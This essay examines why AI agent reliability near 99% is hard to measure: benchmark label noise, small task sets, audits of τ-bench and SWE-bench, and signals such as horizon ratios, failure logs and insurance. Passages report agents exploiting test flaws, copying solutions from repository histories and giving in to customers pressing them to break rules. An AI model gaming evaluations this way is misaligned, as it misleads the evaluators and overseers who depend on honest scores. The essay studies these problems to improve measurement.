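
Rabanser and colleagues left out almost half of τ-bench's airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. Errors in a benchmark's answer keys, tests or task descriptions, known as label noise, hardly matter while an agent fails most tasks. But once it fails only one task in 100, they can easily outnumber its real failures.

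*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from τ²-bench, a newer version of the same test. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent made every expected change to the database and correctly reported $708, the total cost of the two remaining reservations. It still failed the task because the answer key required 1,628, which included flights the customer had asked to cancel.

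### How label noise creates a false ceiling

Suppose that a share *e* of a benchmark's tasks fail even correct work, and that an agent's true failure rate is *q*. Its measured failure rate is then

*e* + (1 − *e*)*q*.

The measured rate can't fall below *e*, however small *q* becomes. This resembles the floor model, except that the floor comes from the benchmark's faulty tasks, and correcting them would remove it. The table shows the effect when 5% of tasks wrongly fail correct work.

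| True success rate | True failure rate | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 14.50% |
| 99% | 1% | 5.95% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 5.10% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 5.01% |

If an agent's reliability rose from 90% to 99% to 99.9% in successive years, its failure rate would fall steadily, by a factor of ten each year, but anyone who looked only at its scores would think progress had stopped after the first year.

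Chance variation makes small differences even harder to detect. On the same benchmark, an agent with a true success rate of 98% would score about 93.1%, and one with 99.5% would score about 94.5%. The second agent fails a quarter as often, but its measured failure rate is only a fifth lower. With 228 tasks, the size of the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, each score has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 1.6 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the two agents. Removing the 11 or so broken tasks wouldn't solve the problem. The first agent would fail about four of the remaining 217 tasks and the second about one, and a difference of three failures could easily be luck.

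### How many tasks it takes

An agent must complete about 300 independent tasks without a failure to demonstrate 99% reliability with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to demonstrate 99.9%. These figures come from Kalra and Paddock's formula, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/*n* after *n* independent successes with no failures.

An agent has to be much more reliable than the standard requires to be likely to pass such a test. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would complete 300 tasks without a failure only once in 20 attempts. To have a 90% chance of doing so, it would need a success rate of about 99.96%. Evaluators can allow one failure if they use about 475 tasks, or two if they use about 630.

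Running the same tasks again is a poor substitute for running new ones. GPT-5 always solved about a third of METR's tasks near its 50% horizon and never solved another third. If it succeeded half the time on the rest, two runs of the same task would have a correlation of about 0.67. By the formula for correlated judges, METR's six runs per task would provide only as much information as about 1.4 independent runs.

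A benchmark's tasks can also be too similar to one another. *Taxi* (2026) describes an experiment in which four agents judged whether each of the same 2,737 warnings about possible security flaws in code was real. All four were wrong about 574 of the warnings, compared with about 120 if their errors had been unrelated, and 265 of those shared errors came from a single code repository. A benchmark that takes hundreds of tasks from one repository contains much less evidence than its size suggests.

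In METR's January note on the limits of its time-horizon measure, Thomas Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, more than METR had in its entire suite. Label noise, the share of tasks scored incorrectly, would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks at every length were broken, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%, so its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

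METR adds that the very short tasks it would need are harder to design and harder to time people on reliably. A few broken tasks or a different choice of method would also change a high-reliability horizon much more than a 50% horizon.

### What audits have found

Widely used benchmarks have far more noise than Kwa's standard allows. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, checked τ-bench by hand and listed errors in the answer keys of 24 of the 50 airline tasks. In one, a customer complained about a delay but didn't want to change or cancel the flight. The airline's policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the key required a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed. The instructions for 31 of the simulated customers were also too vague. One customer wanted to pay with "the credit card" but had two on file, and the benchmark accepted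 only one.

Cuadron and colleagues estimate that these errors limited airline scores to about 70%. When they corrected the tasks and clarified the instructions, GPT-5's score rose from 45% to 79%, moving it from last to first among the three models they tested. The models' original scores were close, but the change shows that benchmark errors can hide real differences between agents as well as lower all their scores.

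A second audit, in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), found problems in 25 of the 50 tasks. Excluding those tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. But the two audits disagreed about whether 9 of the 50 tasks were sound, and with that much disagreement between careful reviewers, nobody can use the tasks to measure a failure rate of 1%.

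Some of the remaining failures are real model mistakes, though. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks, most of them made up of short questions that involved no tools. They gave each question to several models and inspected every one that at least one model got wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, cleaning cut the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the apparent failures were real. On a test of what pronouns refer to, 90% were real. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, and much better ones have replaced them. But many people had considered these benchmarks finished, and a developer who blamed the last 5% of failures on bad answer keys would have missed real mistakes on easy questions.

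The most prominent audit concerned SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the benchmark were responsible. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Most often, the tests required details that the problem didn't mention, such as a particular function name.

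That comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If the other problems were sound, an agent that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so the tests could have caused most of the gap between 81% and 100%.

### Passes that hide failures

Label noise can also make agents look more reliable than they are. In the same audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter that the problem didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included details from the release notes of the version that introduced the parameter. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. A model that scores well by remembering answers may fail on similar problems in a company's private code.

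OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that human reviewers judged 249 of its 731 tasks to be broken. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or 587. Since the reviewers rejected all but 482 tasks, at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. Some of these tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass, and on others the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or found the answer somewhere.

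OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the coding test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

A verifier can also be too simple to notice a failure. *Veritas* (2026) identifies 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench where the correct solution changes nothing in the database, presumably often because the agent should refuse the request. On these tasks, the verifier can't distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing. Work that passes may still be unacceptable. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study in which the software projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests.

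When agents cheat, their benchmark results depend heavily on how the cheating is scored. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often exploited flaws in the tests or used methods that the tasks didn't allow. The model's estimated time horizon varied enormously depending on whether METR counted those attempts as failures, counted them as successes or left them out, and METR considered none of the three results robust.

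None of these rules is right for every purpose. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense for an employer who wants to know how often the agent does the work as instructed, but it may understate the agent's ability, since the agent might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Leaving such attempts out can remove most of the evidence about the hardest tasks, and METR would have had no data for several of its long tasks. At high success rates, even a little undetected cheating can spoil a measurement. If an agent would otherwise fail 1% of tasks but cheats on those without being caught, it gets a perfect score.

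### What better measurement costs

The simplest repair is to drop the flawed tasks, but that leaves fewer to test with. Without the 24 that Cuadron and colleagues corrected, τ-bench has 26 airline tasks left. A perfect score on those 26 rules out only failure rates above about 11%, so it can't confirm even 90% reliability.

Cleaning a benchmark can also bias it. Auditors usually inspect the tasks that agents fail, so they find correct work that the test rejected but miss bad work that it accepted. If they remove vague requests, they also remove a difficulty that agents face in practice. Customers do say "the credit card" when they have two, and a reliable agent would ask which one they mean.

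Expert review is expensive, and even extensive review misses errors. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts check each of 1,699 candidate problems to select the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. After more than 5,000 reviews, at least 82 of the 500 were flawed. Agents can now do some of this checking. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI used them to run tests and search the code before people made the final judgment.

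Reviewing failures also gets easier as agents improve, because there are fewer of them. On 3,000 tasks with 5% label noise, an agent with a true success rate of 99% would appear to fail about 180 times, and a team could examine every case to find the 30 or so real failures. The 2,820 passes are a bigger problem, because if 1% of them are wrong, the review has missed about 28 failures, nearly as many as it found. To show that fewer than one pass in 1,000 is wrong, reviewers would have to check all of them and find no errors.

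Running an agent on the same task repeatedly reveals failures that a single attempt would miss, and it requires no new tasks. If an agent fails at a particular task 1% of the time, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 runs will fail. Repeated runs still take time and staff. METR says an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, even though the runs should take about a day, because systems break, tasks need fixing and people have to review suspicious runs.

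Generating variants of a question can show whether one odd failure is part of a pattern. Vendrow and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked how many buses a school trip needed, correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats to get 737, then rounded up to 738 even though 737 was exact. They generated similar problems and found that the model made this mistake 20% of the time when the answer was a prime number. But generating variants can also copy errors in the original question. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from GSM8K in later benchmarks, sometimes repeated across many variants of the same question.

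Logs of what agents did can reveal failures that no score includes. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the rules. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were similar. Logs of real use also contain the requests that customers actually make. These logs are especially useful for finding rare disasters, such as a deleted database, because a search can flag everything suspicious and a person can check the few results.

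Ordinary mistakes are much harder to count this way. At ten minutes each, checking the 3,000 randomly chosen cases needed to confirm 99.9% reliability would take reviewers 500 hours. Kirgis and colleagues argue that language models can do much of the reading, since spotting a particular behaviour in a log is easier than doing the task. But when they asked GPT-5 to find flawed tasks in τ-bench, it flagged 35, and the human auditors judged a third of those sound. A model that raises that many false alarms can help people decide where to look, but it can't measure a failure rate of one in 1,000.

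## Which observations would tell the two patterns apart

Confirming a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes thousands of carefully checked tasks, so most evidence about agents' last errors will be indirect for the next few years. Seven observations could help show whether failure rates keep falling by a steady factor (smooth closure) or each further nine of reliability takes much longer than the last (a persistent tail).

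### The gap between 80% and 50% success

Under smooth closure, an agent's 80% horizon should stay at roughly the same fraction of its 50% horizon from one model to the next. Under a persistent tail, that fraction should shrink, because agents would become able to do long tasks faster than they became dependable on short ones.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the 50% and 80% horizons for six models, taken from METR's data file. The 80% horizon was 17% of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, 19% for GPT-5.2, 10% for Claude Opus 4.6, 23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16% for GPT-5.4 and 18% for an early version of Claude Mythos. GPT-5's figure in 2025 was also 18%. The horizons seemed to be separating with Opus 4.6, but the low ratio didn't last. The readings up to spring 2026 therefore favour smooth closure.

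They favour it only weakly. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos's 80% horizon runs from 1.6 to 6.7 hours, and a steady ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon doesn't guarantee a steady ratio for the 99% horizon. Cheating can also distort the ratio. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate. If reviewers miss some illegitimate successes, these will probably inflate the 50% horizon more than the 80% horizon, and the ratio will fall even though the agent's honest work is as reliable as before.

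### The time from 90% to 99%

A more direct test is to record when the best agent first exceeds success rates of 90%, 99% and 99.9% on the same kind of tasks, after reviewers have fixed any faulty tasks. The two intervals between these dates would be roughly equal if errors fall smoothly, but if the last errors persist, the second interval would be several times as long as the first, or agents would never reach 99.9%.

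Most repaired benchmarks are too small for this. GPT-5 scored 79% on the airline tasks that Cuadron and colleagues corrected in 2025, but even a perfect score on those 50 tasks would rule out only failure rates above about 6%. Developers can also train on published tasks, so an agent may pass 99% of the test tasks long before it is that reliable at work. Testers would need to write new tasks to the same specification for each round.

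### How new the failures are

A company that uses agents can estimate much sooner, from its own records, how likely the next failure is to be of a new type. Suppose it logs 1,000 failures in each of two quarters and sorts them by type. In the first quarter, 400 types occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate then gives a 40% chance (400/1,000) that the next failure will be of a type not in the log.

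If only 100 types occur once in the second quarter, the chance is 10%, and the company seems to be running out of new kinds of failure. If 390 types occur once, the chance is 39%. Luck could easily explain a difference of ten types, so new kinds make up about the same share of the company's failures as before.

These percentages measure how new the failures are, not how many there are, so they aren't enough to call the first result smooth closure or the second a persistent tail. The table therefore adds an overall failure rate to each case.

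| | Failures of a new type | Overall failure rate | Runs that fail in a new way |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Second quarter, 100 types seen once | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Second quarter, 390 types seen once | 39% | 0.1% | 0.039% |

In the case with 100 types seen once, the agent fails as often as it did before, mostly in ways that the company knows about and hasn't fixed. In the case with 390, the agent fails a tenth as often, so the company needed a million runs instead of 100,000 to collect its 1,000 failures. Repairing common failures can raise the share of new types, because rare ones then make up more of what is left. The last column is therefore the one to follow. It should fall by a steady factor under smooth closure and more and more slowly under a persistent tail.

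The count also depends on how reviewers define a type. "Shipped from the wrong warehouse" and "ignored a customer's special rule" could describe the same failure, and broader labels produce fewer new types. The same reviewers should sort both logs by the same rules, without knowing which quarter each failure came from. New customers can also bring new kinds of failure, so the company should compare the same mix of work in both quarters.

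Most such logs are private. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues propose a system like aviation's, where people report incidents anonymously in a standard form. If companies used the same labels for failures, outsiders could count new types across the industry.

### Whether repairs last

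Developers can also keep every failure they have repaired and test each new model on them to see what share of the repairs fail. If each release breaks 5% of earlier repairs and developers add 100 new ones, progress stops at about 2,000 working repairs, because each release then breaks as many as it adds. At 1%, progress would stop at about 10,000. The remaining errors can close smoothly only if this share is very small or keeps falling.

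Running each failed request only once on a new model can make repairs look much better than they are. Suppose developers have logged 500 failures, each on a different request that the old model gets wrong only once in 100 attempts. If they run each request once on the new model, they should expect about five failures even if the two models are identical, and could conclude that they had fixed 99% of the problems. To measure the actual improvement, they need to run both models many times on each request. Rewording the requests would show whether the new model has learned more than the original examples.

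Princeton University's submission warns that newer models aren't always more reliable and that every update can change how an agent behaves. The warning is based on overall reliability scores, which don't show how often particular failures return. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again after two updates. This is clearer evidence that a failure can return after a repair, but it is only one case.

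### Fields without dedicated training

Optimists expect training in some fields to remove errors in others. If they are right, agents should improve about as fast in fields for which developers have built no training tasks as in fields for which they have. If developers have to remove rare failures field by field, the fields without training tasks should fall further behind.

The evidence is mixed. METR has found similar exponential trends in agents' time horizons across several fields, although the horizons differ greatly in length. It has also found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that models remain weaker at work that needs judgment.

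The rate of improvement between models is more informative than a low score, which may only mean that the field is hard. Outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, and a field stops being a fair test once developers start buying training tasks for it. Testers could reduce this problem by choosing occupations at random after a model is released.

### Running without human help

In a study of agent autonomy, Anthropic timed how long Claude Code worked on each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The longest turns nearly doubled in length by January 2026, then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled. The median turn stayed near 45 seconds throughout.

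These times are a poor measure of reliability because the difficulty of the work wasn't fixed, and a faster model finishes the same job sooner. An interruption also doesn't always mean that the agent made a mistake. People supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they had already got enough help. Stopping to ask a sensible question also ends an agent's unassisted run, though it may make the agent more reliable.

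Anthropic's internal figures are more useful. Between August and December 2025, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest category of tasks doubled. But Claude itself classified the difficulty and judged the success, and staff could have changed the mix of work they gave it.

OpenAI comes closer to holding task difficulty constant by grouping its researchers' requests according to how long a person would need. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that unassisted success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Some of the gain may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. OpenAI's September report found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least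 one human intervention, so a success rate that ignores such help can greatly overstate how well agents work alone.

The shorter tasks give a rough idea of what smooth closure would look like. Agents' success rate on them rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, which multiplied the odds of success by about 2.9. If the odds kept growing at that pace, agents would reach 90% in early 2028 and 99% about 16 months later, in mid-2029. Under a persistent tail, agents might also reach 90% in early 2028 but then take much longer to reach 99%. Results from 2028 could therefore distinguish the two patterns, which the rise from 23% to 46% can't do.

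### Who pays for an agent's errors

If agents become reliable, insurers should find it easier to cover their mistakes, and premiums should fall steeply. Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability on the same job, for example, cuts expected losses tenfold if the average mistake costs the same. If rare, expensive failures persist, insurers are more likely to exclude them, cap payouts at low amounts or charge high premiums.

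Insurers have recently moved towards excluding AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wordings, introduced three exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI (Insurance Journal, 2026). Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage under cover for products and completed work. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional liability, which applies to almost any use of AI.

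The standard exclusions are optional for insurers. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, from Insurance News, describes insurers as moving from "discussing to implementing" them, but in July neither a lawyer who follows the market nor a Verisk executive who helped write the wordings knew how many insurers had adopted them. Some insurers may prefer to charge extra instead. According to the website Insure Your Agent, one insurer began offering specific AI liability cover in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million per organisation in January 2026. Exclusions are still more common, according to the law firm Fenwick.

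The exclusions cover far more than agents' mistakes, so although they fit a persistent tail, they aren't strong evidence for one. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes their definition of generative AI, which covers any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code. Most AI lawsuits so far have concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, and an insurer worried about those could exclude even a perfectly reliable agent. An insurer might also fear that one faulty model would cause thousands of customers to claim on the same day, however low the average failure rate was.

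Sellers' warranties would be more direct evidence. A 2024 ruling made Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, so companies that use agents have good reason to ask sellers to share the cost of errors. If a seller promised to pay for the damage rather than just refund the subscription, with a high limit and few excluded tasks, that would suggest it believes serious failures are rare. But sellers can also offer generous terms to win customers, or restrict the agent to easy work, so the price and the permitted tasks matter as much as the promise.

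### Why records and accidents are weak evidence

Both sides expect agents to keep breaking benchmark records, so new records alone would not tell the two patterns apart. Agents could set a record for the longest task they complete with 50% success without making any progress at 99%. A record score on a test with faulty tasks may only reflect better guesses about which answers the test accepts.

Single accidents can't tell us which pattern holds. Suppose agents carry out 100 million tasks in a year. If one task in 100,000 ends in a serious failure, there will be about 1,000 serious failures that year. If one in 10 million does, there will be about ten. Newspapers will have serious failures to report in either case, such as a deleted database, although the second set of agents is a hundred times as reliable. To learn anything from accidents, we need to know how many there were, how many tasks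 the agents attempted and how bad the results were.

### Which signals come first

Developers could learn from their own records within months whether new kinds of failure are becoming rarer and whether repairs last, but outsiders seldom see those records. Horizon ratios are public and available almost as early, but they are weak evidence of 99% reliability. Insurance will probably lag behind the technology, since insurers want several years of claims before they trust a lower failure rate.

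| Observation | Smooth closure | Persistent tail | Latest reading | Timing and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Stays level | Shrinks | 10% to 23%, with no clear trend | Early, public |
| Time for each nine on repaired tests | About equal | Much longer each time | GPT-5 at 79% on 50 corrected tasks | Late, public |
| Runs that fail in a new way | Fall by a steady factor | Fall more and more slowly | Depends on companies' logs | Early, mostly private |
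| Repaired failures that return | Very few | Enough to cancel new repairs | Newer models not always more reliable | Early, mostly private |
| Success in untrained fields | Rises about as fast as elsewhere | Falls further behind | Similar trends in several fields, but weak judgment | Fairly early, partly public |
| Unassisted success on work of fixed difficulty | Keeps approaching 100% | Levels off | 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks | Fairly early, partly public |
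| Liability for errors | Wider cover, lower premiums | Exclusions and low limits remain | New exclusions, some cover up to $25 million | Late, partly public |

### Terms for a bet

A fair bet needs thresholds set so that a small forecasting error won't change the result. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon, with a range of 15 to 40 hours (her 20th and 80th percentiles). Seven weeks later, she guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November estimate of about a working week was near the top of her January range and well below her later guess.

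The following terms are the author's proposal. An independent group would write three tests, to be held on 1 July of 2027, 2028 and 2029, each with 3,000 office tasks from ten occupations chosen at random. It would use pilot tasks to set the difficulty so that the best publicly available agent fails about 10% of the first test, and would keep the same difficulty for the other two. Agents would get one attempt per task, with no human help except answers to reasonable questions, and could spend no more than a person's wages for the same work. Reviewers would check every result, including the passes.

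Half the stake would depend on how quickly the failure rate falls. The optimists would win that half if the best agent fails no more than 15 tasks (0.5%) in July 2029, and the sceptics would win it if the agent fails at least 30 (1%). Anything in between would be a draw. The failure rate would be about 0.3% by then if it fell tenfold every 16 months, as OpenAI's figures imply, and about 1.6% if it fell tenfold every 30 months, the slow end of the pace Karpathy described at Tesla.

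The other half would depend on whether progress slows, because a failure rate that falls slowly but steadily isn't a persistent tail. The sceptics would win this half if agents gain less than half as many nines in the second year as in the first. For example, if the failure rate falls from 10% to 2% by July 2028, the optimists would need it to fall to about 0.9% or lower by July 2029. Each side could win one half if agents improve very quickly at first and then slow down.

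Some optimists should find these terms generous. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that in 2027 AI will probably become good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the bet should lapse if governments or companies halt the release of better models for more than six months. Someone could accept the forecast and still back the sceptics, because an AI system could be an outstanding researcher and yet get one invoice in 50 wrong.
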